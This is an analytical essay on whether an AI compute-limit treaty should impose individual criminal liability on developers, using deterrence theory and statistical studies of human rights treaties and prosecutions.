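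Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that a company often cannot punish its staff severely enough. In their example, an accident does $500,000 of harm. An employee can cut its probability from 4 to 1 per cent by taking care, which costs him $2,000 and reduces the expected harm by $15,000. But the company can withhold at most about $32,000 in wages, and cutting the chance of that loss by three points is worth less than $1,000 to him, so he doesn't take care. If the state can also take $100,000 of his savings, taking care is worth about $4,000 to him, so he does. Where fines are still too small, Polinsky and Shavell favour adding prison, provided that its cost to society is low enough.

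The company in that example wants careful employees because it pays for their accidents, but a company may want to break a compute limit. In a hypothetical case, a banned training run would earn a company $2 billion and carry a 20 per cent chance of a $5 billion fine. The expected fine is $1 billion, so the company comes out $1 billion ahead on average. Its chief executive, who owns 1 per cent of the shares, expects to gain $20 million from the run and lose $10 million through the fine, so she approves it.

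If she also faces a 5 per cent chance of five years in prison, and would pay $250 million to avoid the sentence, the expected cost to her is $12.5 million. That turns her $10 million gain into a $2.5 million loss, so she refuses, even though the run is just as profitable for the company. To stop her with a fine alone, the government would have to raise it above $10 billion, which the company might not have.

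This result is easy to reverse. If her chance of prison drops below 4 per cent, she approves the run again. Although the company cannot serve a prison sentence for her, the board could pay her to risk one. A $3 million bonus would cover her expected loss and take up little of the company's profit. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that employees who risk a fine demand higher wages, so the company ends up paying part of the penalty.

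Such a bonus would be awkward to arrange without creating evidence against the board, and many executives would not accept five years in prison for any plausible sum. *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels* (Werden, Hammond and Barnett, 2011) reports a conversation between a senior executive and a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division. The executive said the company could look after him if only money was at stake, but once his liberty was, "there is nothing that the company can do for me".

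Werden and his co-authors were antitrust officials defending their own methods. Ginsburg and Wright (2014) also call jail the "single greatest deterrent" to cartels, but they are quoting Hammond, so this is hardly independent support. Wider research on corporate crime is less encouraging. *What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 studies and found that, among measures used alone, only regulatory policy, such as regular inspections, significantly deterred companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations of measures worked more consistently, on individuals as well as companies. CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime policies, reports that an earlier review by much the same team found no significant effect of punitive sanctions on company-level offending across ten studies. Those sanctions were a mixture, so the finding is weak evidence about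 jailing executives in particular, but better evidence against relying on punishment without inspectors.

### Why the odds matter more than the sentence

The 5 per cent chance of prison in the example could be the product of a 50 per cent chance that inspectors detect the run, a 25 per cent chance that prosecutors then charge the chief executive, an 80 per cent chance that a court convicts her, and a 50 per cent chance that the judge chooses prison. A treaty duty to prosecute is meant to raise the chance of a charge. If it raised that chance from 25 to 75 per cent, her chance of prison would triple, whereas perfect detection would only double it.

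Doubling a sentence seems to deter people much less than doubling the odds of being caught, although in theory the two should work equally well. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and neither did the harsher penalties that apply in Florida from the age of 18. But in a randomised trial, the imminent threat of a short jail term persuaded many people to pay overdue fines. Tyler (2025) also ranks the likelihood of punishment first among deterrents and its severity last.

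Most of this research concerns ordinary crime, and executives may respond differently. They probably have more to lose from the arrest itself, because its harms, according to Nagin, include lost social and economic standing. Dancy and Sikkink likewise count indictments and detentions that never led to a verdict, because they consider prosecution harmful even to someone who goes free. For an AI treaty, a two-year sentence that prosecutors regularly seek would probably deter more than a twenty-year sentence nobody expects to see. MIRI's commentary wrongly emphasizes severity when it suggests that penalties "may need to be severe".

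### What a precise duty gives to lawyers

Whether prosecutors bring charges depends partly on whether anyone can make them justify doing nothing. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, offer a useful way to compare treaties on this point. They measure how "legalized" an arrangement is along three dimensions:

- Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it covers.
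- Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids.
- Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts, have to interpret and apply the rule.

The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Convention against Torture both bind their members, but the torture convention is more precise. If a prosecutor ignores a case of torture, the government can answer a claim under the covenant by offering compensation. Under the torture convention, the victim's lawyer can point to a specific step, submitting the case to prosecutors, and ask a judge whether it happened. The convention also delegates more, because it relies on foreign courts as well as domestic ones.

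Precision matters especially in agreements between states because there are few courts to settle what a vague clause means. Abbott and colleagues point out that governments mostly interpret their own promises. One of their examples of vague drafting is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's duty to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith", and a government can claim to be meeting that duty more or less indefinitely.

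"The Concept of Legalization" classes the International Criminal Court as high on obligation, precision and delegation to third parties, and the US–Soviet arms control treaties as high on the first two but low on delegation. The MIRI drafts look more like the arms control treaties, with exact compute limits and no criminal court. Most arms control agreements also let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government could use such a clause to withdraw before its leading developer is tried, although it would still have to deal with its own criminal statute.

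A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. In an example that Abbott and colleagues borrow from Fred Schauer, drivers told to "drive slowly" may go slower than drivers given a 55-mile-per-hour limit. Similarly, a developer facing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can legally train a model with 9.9 × 10²³.

The bigger difficulty for AI is finding someone to bring the case. Some torture victims and their relatives will spend decades in court, but a banned training run that goes smoothly leaves nobody with an obvious injury. Rival companies, campaign groups and former employees might try, but many courts would question their standing to sue. Drafters could address this by giving the treaty's agency, or other member governments, the right to have an independent body review any decision not to prosecute.

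Treaties may also matter less than lawyers tend to think. Dancy and Sikkink note that the first human rights prosecutions in Greece, Portugal, Argentina and Bolivia, between 1975 and 1983, made no reference to international human rights law. A precise treaty duty may still help a willing prosecutor or a persistent litigant.

### Professional norms and unlawful orders

Criminal law can also influence people who never calculate an expected penalty. Werden and his co-authors argue that a prison sentence expresses society's condemnation in a way a fine cannot, and they cite surveys in which potential white-collar offenders weighed the morality of an act as well as what they stood to lose. AI developers recruit from a small pool of specialists. If most of these specialists came to see banned training the way doctors see experimenting on patients without consent, a company would struggle to staff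 the project.

A criminal offence would also help an engineer whose manager tells her to start a banned run. The torture convention does not accept a superior's order as a justification, and the Rome Statute accepts it only in narrow circumstances. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, she would risk prosecution by obeying. She could tell her manager that they would both be committing a crime, which is harder to dismiss than an ethical objection. The manager could still replace her, so the whistleblower protections in MIRI's drafts would need to cover people who refuse such orders.

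All this assumes that AI researchers can agree, but they are divided on whether large training runs are wrong at all. Some would see a convicted colleague as the victim of a foolish law. The norm would probably take years to form, so a treaty that needs to work quickly cannot rely on it.

### Protecting a national champion

A government may be reluctant to jail the head of a company it depends on for tax revenue, military technology and prestige. If political pressure cut the chance of a charge in the earlier example from 25 per cent to 1 per cent, the chief executive's chance of prison would fall from 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and she would approve the run.

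The International Criminal Court's power to step in is meant to prevent this. Dutton stresses in *Explaining State Commitment to the International Criminal Court* that the court, not the state, decides whether the state is unwilling to prosecute. But this power helps little with American and Chinese developers, who would mostly be outside the court's jurisdiction.

Rivalry between states may do more to get the treaty enforced. Dancy and Sikkink describe an old complaint that human rights treaties lack the enforcement found in trade agreements, where each state has a stake in stopping its partners from cheating. A government that tortures its own citizens does little direct harm to other governments, but one that shelters a banned AI project may threaten them all. American and Chinese officials would therefore watch each other's prosecutions closely. They would watch each other under a treaty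 without individual liability too, but a duty to prosecute would give them a concrete question to ask, namely who has been charged.

### Would the states that matter still join?

States have good reason to avoid a treaty that might put their own people in prison. In Dutton's theory, a government should join a strongly enforced treaty only if it can comply. Abbott and Snidal (2000) find in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states and other actors often prefer softer commitments. A harsher treaty may therefore have fewer members but better compliance among them.

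An individual-liability treaty can prevent more banned training runs than a state-only treaty even if fewer states join, as another invented example shows. Suppose 100 similar states would each host one banned run a year without a treaty. If 90 join a state-only treaty that prevents half of its members' runs, it prevents 45. If only 60 join an individual-liability treaty that prevents 80 per cent of its members' runs, it prevents 48. With 56 members, the individual-liability treaty would prevent slightly fewer than 45.

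The 80 per cent could also be misleading. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation* that compliance with treaties is often high because states agree to do little more than they would have done anyway. If the 60 members never planned any banned runs, the treaty prevented nothing. The same selection effect makes the statistics on joining hard to interpret.

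AI capability is also concentrated in a few countries, so the example needs changing. In the new version, two states each have 45 per cent of the capability to carry out banned runs, and the other 98 share the remaining 10 per cent. The compliance rates stay the same, and the measure is the share of dangerous activity that each treaty prevents.

| Treaty and members | Share of capability covered | Share of activity prevented |
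|---|---|---|
| State-only; both leading states and most others | 99% | 49.5% |
| Individual-liability; both leading states and a majority of others | 96% | 76.8% |
| Individual-liability; one leading state and a majority of others | 51% | 40.8% |
| Individual-liability; neither leading state, a majority of others | 6% | 4.8% |

If one leading state refused to join, the other would probably refuse to restrain itself alone, so the realistic outcomes are roughly that both join or neither does. If a treaty binding only states was certain to attract both, adding criminal liability would be worthwhile only if the chance of keeping both was above about 62 per cent. The number of smaller countries that ratified would barely affect the answer. If a single run could be catastrophic, even these percentages overstate the value of partial coverage.

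Supporters of criminal liability can reply that strong enforcement doesn't always deter states from joining a treaty. Dutton points out that most states rejected a milder 1994 design for the International Criminal Court, which would have left them far more control, and that more than 100 had joined the stronger version by 2011. But the United States, China and Russia, the states whose signatures matter in the two-state example, stayed out.

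Criminal liability might even attract a suspicious government, because it would make the other side's promise more believable. Dutton cites Beth Simmons and Allison Danner's theory that some governments join the International Criminal Court to limit what they can do later. The United States might trust a Chinese commitment more if Chinese executives faced prison for breaking it. Governments would also find the clause easier to accept if it relied on national courts instead of an international one.

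Drafters could leave individual criminal liability out of the first treaty and add it later. States began protecting the ozone layer with a vague convention in 1985 and agreed the much more precise Montreal Protocol in 1987. The same sequence seems more promising for AI, provided the first agreement already limits training, since a vague one would be of little use if developers are moving quickly.

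### Concealment and silence

An executive who risks prison has a stronger reason to delete records, disguise a large training run as several small ones, or move the project abroad. Hamdani and Klement show that very harsh penalties on professional firms can discourage them from looking for misconduct. Their argument is about firms, but a manager who could be jailed for what an internal audit finds has a similar reason not to commission one.

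The threat of prison can also persuade people to report violations. Werden and his co-authors say it gives cartel members their greatest incentive to confess in return for leniency. A large training run involves many people, and each has to worry that a colleague will go to the authorities first. This works only if the law clearly rewards whoever reports, which MIRI's drafts do not do.

Critics of human rights trials worry that a dictator who expects prosecution will cling to power. Similarly, AI developers who had already broken the treaty's limit might hurry to finish, hoping the resulting system would make them too valuable or too powerful to prosecute. This is speculative, but the treaty exists because of what such a system might do. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by guaranteeing a much lighter sentence to developers who stop early.

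Accident reports need different treatment, because most come from people who did nothing deliberately wrong. An engineer may keep quiet about a model that behaved dangerously if she thinks her report could be used as evidence against her. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an inadvertent violation, though not for crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly punish only knowing breaches of the limits and bar prosecutors from using safety reports against the people who file them. That would remove most of the legal risk, but some employees might still be afraid to report because they hadn't read the exemptions.

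### Convicting a few people while the state escapes blame

A government caught permitting a banned project could convict two engineers and claim that this settled the matter. To guard against this, an AI treaty could copy the Rome Statute's rule that convicting individuals does not affect the state's responsibility. Limiting the offence to people in control, as with the crime of aggression, would also make it harder to blame junior staff for their superiors' decisions.

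Companies raise a similar problem. Polinsky and Shavell would reduce a company's liability by the amount its employees pay in fines, because charging twice for the same harm makes useful products too expensive. That reasoning suits accidents in an otherwise desirable business. A ban is meant to stop the activity, so an employee's prison sentence is no reason to reduce the penalty on the company or the state. None of these rules can stop other governments from accepting a scapegoat to avoid a confrontation.

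### How to tell which arguments are right

Dancy and Sikkink propose testing for legal leverage by comparing the content of treaties. If litigants and judges can use precise duties, ratifying a treaty that requires prosecution should be associated with more prosecutions than ratifying one that only promises a remedy. Ratifying a treaty on a subject that rarely leads to trials, such as children's rights, should make no difference. If all three kinds of treaty are equally associated with prosecutions, the more likely explanation is that some governments believe in human rights and would have held the trials anyway.

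The other arguments also predict things that researchers could observe.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Violations fall when prosecution becomes more likely, even without longer sentences | Violations fall just as much where nobody expects a trial |
| Professional norms | Specialists refuse banned work even where the risk of arrest is low | Refusals stop when enforcement weakens |
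| Shielding | Prosecutors charge junior staff, foreigners and political opponents, but not the heads of favoured companies | Governments convict powerful insiders |
| Refusal to join | States with the most capability or the worst records stay out or enter reservations | Those states join and accept the duty to prosecute |
| Silence about accidents | Voluntary safety reports fall after a well-publicised prosecution | Reporting holds steady |
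| Scapegoating | Compensation and reform dry up once a few people are in prison | Convictions lead to further claims against the state |

Concealment is the hardest to test, because fewer recorded violations could mean that people are obeying the law or hiding violations better. Telling the two apart requires a measure that suspects cannot easily control. For torture, that might be medical examinations of former prisoners. For AI, it might be a comparison of a data centre's electricity use with the training runs its owner has declared.

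## Statistical studies of treaties and domestic prosecutions

Dancy and Sikkink tested legal leverage using data from 1976 to 2009 and found that countries that had joined more individual-liability treaties were more likely to hold trials. This finding is encouraging for anyone who wants a similar clause in an AI treaty, but it depends on some questionable choices about how to count treaties, and the association with convictions was negative.

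Geoff Dancy, a political scientist, wrote or co-wrote nearly all the research discussed below, and most of it uses versions of one database of trials. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected teams would be.

### How the study counted treaties and trials

Dancy and Sikkink sorted thirteen treaties according to whether they protect physical integrity rights and whether they provide for prosecuting individuals:

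- The individual-liability treaties are the Genocide Convention, the Convention against Torture, the Rome Statute, the 2006 convention on enforced disappearance and the American Convention on Human Rights.
- The state-only treaties on the same rights are the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the European and African human rights treaties, and a European convention on torture from 1987.
- The treaties on other rights cover economic and social rights, women, children and migrant workers.

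Dancy and Sikkink left the Geneva Conventions out of the scores, although these treaties also call for trials. Nearly every state has joined them, so including them would have done little to distinguish countries.

A country's score for each kind of treaty in a given year is the number it has ratified divided by the number open for ratification. In 1985, for example, three individual-liability treaties were open, so a country that had ratified two scored 0.67. A country that joins with a reservation gets full credit, because Dancy and Sikkink saw no consistent way to lower its score.

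The trial data come from the US State Department's annual human rights reports and show whether each country prosecuted anyone in a given year. Any step from an indictment or extradition request to a sentence counts, provided the country has at least a minimum capacity for fair trials. The definition covers routine cases against police officers as well as trials of generals. Because the outcome is recorded only as yes or no, it doesn't reflect the number of prosecutions, the rank of the defendants, or whether anyone was convicted.

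The data provide poor coverage of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI treaty. The State Department doesn't report on the United States, and the fair-trial requirement probably excludes many Chinese court cases.

Countries also hold trials for reasons unrelated to treaties. To help account for these reasons, the statistical models include controls for region, the share of neighbouring countries that have held trials, civil war, the type of transition to democracy, how democratic the country is, how independent its courts are, the level of repression, wealth, population and the country's own earlier trials. Controlling for repression is necessary because a country with more torturers has more people to prosecute.

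### The link with trials

Dancy and Sikkink used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor is related to the odds of an event. Odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 25 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 3. The regression produces a coefficient for each factor, and raising e (about 2.718) to the power of that coefficient gives an odds ratio. In this study, the odds ratio is the odds for a country that has joined every treaty of one kind divided by the odds for an otherwise similar country that has joined none.

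The table gives each coefficient with its odds ratio in brackets. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. "Transitional trials" are trials in new democracies for crimes committed under the previous regime. A country-year is one country observed for one year.

| Kind of treaty | All trials (3,828 country-years) | Transitional trials (1,465 country-years) | Convictions (218 country-years with a transitional trial) |
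|---|---|---|---|
| Individual-liability | 0.822* (2.28) | 0.859* (2.36) | −1.252* (0.29) |
| State-only, same rights | −0.041 (0.96) | 0.530 (1.70) | 2.170* (8.76) |
| Other rights | −0.574* (0.56) | 0.181 (1.20) | −0.292 (0.75) |

For all trials, joining every individual-liability treaty is associated with 2.28 times the odds of a trial in a given year than joining none, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 3.4. Governments usually join treaties one at a time, and each ratification corresponds to a smaller increase. A country that ratified the Convention against Torture in 1990 would have raised its score by a third, which corresponds to odds about 1.3 times as high. If its chance of holding a trial in a given year had been 25 per cent, the corresponding chance after ratification would be about 30 per cent.

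Dancy and Sikkink write that moving from no commitment (a score of 0) to full commitment (a score of 1) increases the probability of trials "by around thirty percent". They got this figure by comparing the predicted probabilities at the two scores, with every other variable set to its average.

The reported rise of 30 per cent is hard to reconcile with the table. An odds ratio of 2.36 can raise a probability by at most about 21 percentage points. If the figure is a relative increase, such as from 10 to 13 per cent, the starting probability would have to be about 60 per cent, but only about 15 per cent of the country-years in the transitional sample had a trial. Starting from 15 per cent, the table implies a rise to about 29 per cent, so 30 per cent may be the resulting probability rather than the increase. The odds ratios are safer to use than the 30 per cent figure.

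Other results also matter for treaty design. A country was more likely to hold trials if its neighbours had, which fits the idea that governments copy each other. Dancy and Sikkink also used a British legal tradition as a rough stand-in for dualism, and found that countries with one held no fewer trials. However, they did not test whether treaties have less effect in those countries, so it remains unclear whether dualism weakens a treaty's effect.

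### Whether the clause makes the difference

The case for an individual-liability clause depends on comparing treaties that have one with treaties that don't. Dancy and Sikkink report a significant coefficient for individual-liability treaties and an insignificant one for state-only treaties, and they take this as evidence that "treaties with teeth" lead states to prosecute. This is a common statistical mistake, because an insignificant result is consistent with no effect but may also be consistent with a large one. In the sample of all trials, the confidence interval for state-only treaties runs from about half the odds to nearly double.

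The right test is whether the two coefficients differ from each other. Each has a standard error, which measures how imprecise it is, and combining the two gives a standard error for the gap between them. Assuming that the two estimates are uncorrelated, the calculation for all trials is:

(0.822 + 0.041) ÷ √(0.208² + 0.339²) = 0.863 ÷ 0.398 ≈ 2.2

The usual threshold is 1.96, so the gap is just significant. For transitional trials, the calculation gives a very different answer:

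(0.859 − 0.530) ÷ √(0.424² + 0.629²) = 0.329 ÷ 0.759 ≈ 0.4

Most research on the subject has concentrated on new democracies. Among them, there is no good statistical evidence that individual-liability treaties are more strongly linked to trials than treaties that hold only states liable. The evidence for a stronger link comes from the larger sample, which includes routine police cases.

Even 2.2 is probably too high. States that join one kind of human rights treaty tend to join the others, so it is hard to separate the treaties' effects in a regression, and overestimating one effect tends to mean underestimating the other. A correlation of −0.3 between the two estimates would be enough to bring the figure below 1.96. Dancy and Sikkink did not report a direct test of the difference, which would have settled this.

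Treaties on other rights served as a check on the method, so their coefficient should have been about zero. In the sample of all trials, however, joining these treaties is associated with odds of prosecution little more than half as high, a statistically significant result. Dancy and Sikkink suggest that governments committed to economic and social rights may care less about punishing violations of civil rights, but they call this speculation. A simpler reading is that the scores partly measure what kind of country joins which treaties, regardless of the treaties' content. If that can produce a spurious negative association for children's rights, it could also produce a spurious positive one for torture.

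### Problems with the scores

A composite score does not show which treaty accounts for an effect. The Convention against Torture should be much more useful to a lawyer in an ordinary police case than the Genocide Convention, but joining either adds the same amount to the score. The score can also fall when a government has done nothing. A country that had joined all three individual-liability treaties by 1997 scored 1, but its score dropped to 0.75 when the Rome Statute opened for ratification the next year.

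Regional treaties cause a bigger problem because countries outside the region cannot join them. Only countries in the Americas can join the American Convention, so no country elsewhere can reach full commitment to individual-liability treaties. No country has been able to reach full commitment to the state-only treaties since the African Charter opened in 1981, because a state cannot join both the European and the African system. From 1987 the highest possible state-only score was 0.75 in Europe, 0.5 in Africa and 0.25 everywhere else. An odds ratio for moving from 0 to 1 on that score therefore describes a change that no country could make. The narrow range also makes the effect of state-only treaties harder to estimate, which may be one reason it isn't significant.

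Dancy and Sikkink knew that regional treaties would favour some countries, so they included controls for region. These help, but they cannot correct for differences within a region. Nearly all of Latin America, where many of the trials took place, joined the American Convention, but the United States and Canada never did. Dancy (2013) compiled a list of democratic transitions for his doctoral research, *The Impact of Human Rights Law in Time*, in which Latin America and the Caribbean account for about 45 per cent of all transitional trials up to 2010.

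The American Convention's place in its group is also doubtful. It is there because of the Inter-American Court's rulings against amnesties, not because of its text. The rulings that Dancy and Sikkink cite date from 2001 and 2010, but the convention counts towards the score from 1976. The court was also responding to a region where victims were already demanding trials, so the classification partly depends on the outcome it is meant to explain. Dancy and Sikkink do not report results with the convention moved to the state-only group, which would show how much its classification affects their findings.

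None of the draft AI treaties has a court like the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. If much of the measured effect comes from that court, copying the wording of the Convention against Torture into an AI treaty would achieve less than the odds ratio suggests.

### Governments that wanted trials anyway

A new democratic government may both join human rights treaties and prosecute its predecessors because it wants to break with the past. Argentina did both within a few years of its return to democracy. In the data, such a case would look the same as one in which a treaty caused the trials.

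Dancy and Sikkink compare different kinds of treaty. This is a reasonable way to rule out general enthusiasm for human rights as the explanation for more trials, because an enthusiastic government should join every kind. But a government might specifically want to punish torturers, and so both join the treaties that require punishment and hold more trials. Comparing each country before and after ratification would remove fixed differences of this kind, but not the effects of a change of government. The published models mostly compare different countries.

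Dancy's later dissertation gives some reason for doubt. He modelled the number of transitional prosecutions each year and found no significant link with an index of treaty ratification. The coefficient was −0.298 in a model covering 95 transitions and almost exactly zero in a simpler one covering 101. The index may combine several kinds of treaty, so this isn't a clean replication. The estimates are also imprecise, and are compatible with anything from a large fall in trials to a near doubling.

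Peaceful protest was a better predictor. New democracies started about 55 per cent more prosecutions in years following non-violent dissent, and they also started more where the old regime had been more repressive. Dancy concluded that leaders prosecute mainly because their own citizens demand it, and that foreign pressure and imitation matter less. This would put an AI treaty at a disadvantage, because few people would march to demand the trial of an executive whose banned training run had hurt nobody. More might do so if they came to see such runs as a threat to their lives.

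### More trials but fewer convictions

When a new democracy held a trial, it was less likely to convict anyone that year if it had joined more individual-liability treaties (odds ratio 0.29) and more likely to if it had joined more state-only treaties (odds ratio 8.76). The two coefficients differ by about 3.4 standard errors, the clearest contrast in the table.

Dancy and Sikkink call this a "lingering puzzle" and hesitate to accept it at face value. They had only 218 country-years of data, and the confidence interval for state-only treaties runs from 1.7 to about 46. The 8.76 figure also applies to a country with a score that no country can have. For a Latin American or Asian country, joining the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights would have raised the odds by a more believable factor of 1.7.

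Timing could explain part of the result. Large trials can last for years, and the model's outcome is whether a country had a conviction in a given year. A country whose only trial lasts six years and ends in a guilty verdict has five years without a conviction and one with. If treaties lead to longer and more ambitious trials, they will appear to reduce convictions even when everyone is eventually found guilty. Counting defendants and following each one to the end of the case would avoid this problem.

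Outside pressure may also produce trials that the government doesn't much want to win. Dancy and Sikkink give the example of Montenegro, where the European Union's influence helped bring cases to court but few led to a lasting conviction.

A less cynical explanation is that prosecutors normally start with their strongest cases, so a treaty that forces them to take on weaker ones will lower the conviction rate even though no case has become harder to win. If so, the total number of convictions should stay the same or rise.

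As a rough check using the table, suppose a new democracy has a 15 per cent chance of holding a transitional trial in a given year, and half of its trial years produce a conviction, which is close to what the table's fit statistics imply for the real sample. Its chance of a conviction in any year is then 7.5 per cent. With full commitment to individual-liability treaties, its chance of a trial rises to 29 per cent, but only 22 per cent of trial years produce a conviction, so its chance of a conviction in any year is about 6.5 per cent. On these estimates, the treaties roughly double trials and leave convictions about the same, though the numbers are too imprecise to support a stronger conclusion.

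For an AI developer, this could weaken the threat of prison without removing it. In the previous section's example, a duty to prosecute tripled the chance of a charge, which raised the chief executive's risk of prison from 5 to 15 per cent, assuming that courts convict 80 per cent of those charged. If the odds of conviction fell as far as they do in Dancy and Sikkink's table, courts would convict about 53 per cent, and her risk would be 10 per cent, still twice the original 5 per cent. The risk of arrest would also deter her, at least until executives learned that such charges usually collapse.

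### National laws passed before the crime

Ratification may be the wrong thing to count. Studies of treaties count a country from the day it ratifies, but governments are often slow to create the offence that a prosecutor needs. *The Difference Law Makes* (Berlin and Dancy, 2017) reports that 125 of the 147 parties to the Genocide Convention had a law against genocide. Among those that passed one after ratifying, the median delay was 16 years, and some took as long as 60.

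Berlin and Dancy therefore studied national laws against genocide or crimes against humanity, which they call atrocity laws. They asked whether new democracies that already had such a law held more trials of former officials.

A prosecutor without such a law has three alternatives, all of which the defence can challenge. Parliament can pass a law after the event, as Lithuania did in 1992 to try former Soviet officials for genocide, but most legal systems forbid punishing people for something that was not a crime when they did it. A court can apply international law directly, though judges are reluctant to do this even in monist countries. Or the prosecutor can charge an ordinary crime such as murder, but the time limit for prosecution may have expired, as Bulgaria's Supreme Court ruled it had for communist-era killings. Amnesties are also more likely to cover ordinary crimes than international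 ones.

Berlin and Dancy's data cover 100 countries that became more democratic between 1970 and 2010, with 548 new transitional prosecutions and 358 verdicts. They distinguished atrocity laws that already existed under the old regime from those passed after the transition. This helps reduce the selection effect, because a dictator is unlikely to pass a law intending to be tried under it. Many repressive governments adopted these laws as a technical detail when they modernised the whole criminal code. Guatemala did so in 1973, and prosecutors later used that code against former head of state Efraín Ríos Montt.

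They also used matching, which gives more weight to countries that resemble each other in ways that predict having an atrocity law, such as how democratic they are and whether their neighbours recently rewrote their criminal codes. Matching can only balance measured characteristics. If some old regimes had better-trained lawyers who modernised the code and later staffed the prosecution service, matching would not necessarily correct for that difference.

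New democracies that already had an atrocity law started 2.82 times as many prosecutions per year as those without one, an average of 0.51 against 0.18. They reached 2.25 times as many verdicts, 0.30 a year against 0.13. They also seem to have started their first trial sooner. This result is weaker (p = 0.08) and better treated as suggestive, although Berlin and Dancy argue that it would pass the usual threshold in a one-tailed test, which considers only an effect in the predicted direction.

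Verdicts rose less than prosecutions. Countries with an atrocity law reached about 59 verdicts for every 100 prosecutions, compared with about 74 in countries without one. The difference could easily be due to chance, and verdicts include acquittals. But it fits the idea that better legal tools encourage prosecutors to bring harder cases. In this study, unlike the earlier one, the extra cases still produced more verdicts overall.

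Laws passed after the transition had no significant link with trials. Berlin and Dancy infer that these laws fail because courts object to retroactive punishment. This inference repeats the earlier study's mistake about significance. In the model of prosecutions, the coefficients for the two kinds of law are 1.037 and 0.192, and the gap of about 1.7 standard errors is short of the usual threshold for significance. Court rulings in several countries show that retroactivity is a real obstacle, but these numbers don't establish that it explains the pattern.

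Ratification of the Rome Statute is one of the control variables, and countries that had ratified it started about 47 per cent fewer transitional prosecutions than similar countries that had not. This probably doesn't mean that the statute prevents trials. States could ratify it only from 1998, when many transitions were already old and their main trials were over. The model also controls for atrocity laws passed after the transition, so the ratification coefficient will miss any trials that ratification led to through such laws. Still, anyone who cites Dancy and Sikkink's positive result for individual-liability treaties should mention this negative one too. Ratifying the statute is also different from being investigated under it, and Dancy and Montal argue in *Unintended Positive Complementarity* (2017) that the International Criminal Court's investigations may increase prosecutions in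 national courts.

The results for judicial independence are another reason not to rely on any single coefficient. Dancy and Sikkink found more trials where courts were more independent. Berlin and Dancy found fewer, and suggest that countries with independent courts had less abuse to prosecute in the first place. The two studies used different measures and samples, but either one alone would make the matter look more settled than it is.

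An AI treaty should require states to pass the criminal statute early, because AI is developing so fast that a delay of 16 years would make the clause worthless. The treaty could take effect for a state only once its parliament has made banned training an offence, or it could give states about a year to pass the law.

The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to AI. Atrocity laws help prosecute former officials for old crimes, where amnesties, immunity and time limits are obstacles. A prosecutor charging the head of an AI company over last year's training run would seldom face any of these. Political pressure would be a more likely obstacle, and a statute alone does not remove it.

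### Trials of people who have lost power

Most of these trials took place in countries that had recently gone through a major political change. According to Berlin and Dancy, about 65 per cent of human rights prosecutions between 1970 and 2010 followed a transition to democracy, 32 per cent followed a civil war, and 48 per cent came within two years of a change of leader. These categories overlap, and only 20 per cent of prosecutions fell outside all of them. Because a country can count as a new democracy for decades, the 20 per cent figure somewhat understates how often settled countries hold trials.

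Transitional trials are a poor model for prosecuting AI executives, because the companies that a treaty would most need to restrain are in stable countries and their executives have not lost power. Routine prosecutions of police officers are closer in one respect, because the government is acting against people it still needs. Berlin and Dancy note that governments which punish their own security forces too harshly risk losing their support, and that such campaigns led to coup attempts in Argentina and the Philippines in the 1980s. A police constable has far less leverage than the head of a leading AI company, so a government would probably be less willing to prosecute the executive than even these cases suggest.

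### Letting other people start the case

In many countries of Latin America and Europe, victims can start or join a criminal case under rules on private prosecution. A government that wants to shield someone then has to stop the victims as well as restrain its own prosecutors. As Berlin and Dancy describe the research, Michel and Sikkink (2013) identified this right as a crucial way for campaigners to get trials started. Dancy and Michel (2016) extended the argument to Europe and described early trials as leading to more.

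An AI law could similarly name the parties who can start a case, which would settle any doubt about their standing. Rival companies would have the money to pursue a case but also a motive to bring weak ones, so a judge might need to screen cases first. The United States, which has the most AI developers, leaves criminal prosecution to public prosecutors, so a private right to start a case would be hard to introduce there.

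When a government is reluctant to prosecute, universal jurisdiction offers another route through foreign courts, but they too need a statute that covers the crime. Courts in Norway and Switzerland blocked genocide cases because their national law contained no crime of genocide. For the same reason, the international tribunal for Rwanda refused to transfer a suspect, Michel Bagaragaza, to Norway, which could have charged him only with ordinary homicide. The judges thought that charge would not reflect the gravity of genocide.

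Extradition can depend on when an act became a crime. British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998 because Spain wanted to try him for torture. The House of Lords held that his status as a former head of state did not protect him, but that Britain could extradite him only for acts that were crimes in both Britain and Spain when he allegedly committed them. Britain eventually let him go home on grounds of ill health. Under the same rule, an engineer who carried out a banned training run in 2028 could avoid extradition from any country that did not make such runs a crime until 2029.

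## Who joins such treaties and whether abuses fall afterwards

Before copying an individual-liability clause into an AI agreement, drafters would want to know which governments accept such clauses and whether people behave better afterwards, since a treaty can produce trials without preventing any crimes. These questions are hard to separate because the governments that join may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway.

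### Joining as a way to be believed

States that join the International Criminal Court expose their own leaders to prison, so the court is a good case for studying why governments accept this risk. Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, argue that a government with a violent past may have the most to gain. When it seeks peace after a civil war, its opponents have little reason to trust its promises, especially if it controls the courts. Joining puts its leaders at risk of prosecution for new atrocities, which makes a promise to stop committing them more believable. A democracy with independent judges and a free press can already be held to account at home, so it gains less from joining.

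The study followed 189 countries from 1998 to 2007 and estimated how quickly each type ratified the Rome Statute. The table gives the hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that a country still outside the court was twice as likely to join in the next quarter as one in the comparison group. "Recent" civil wars are those between 1990 and 1997.

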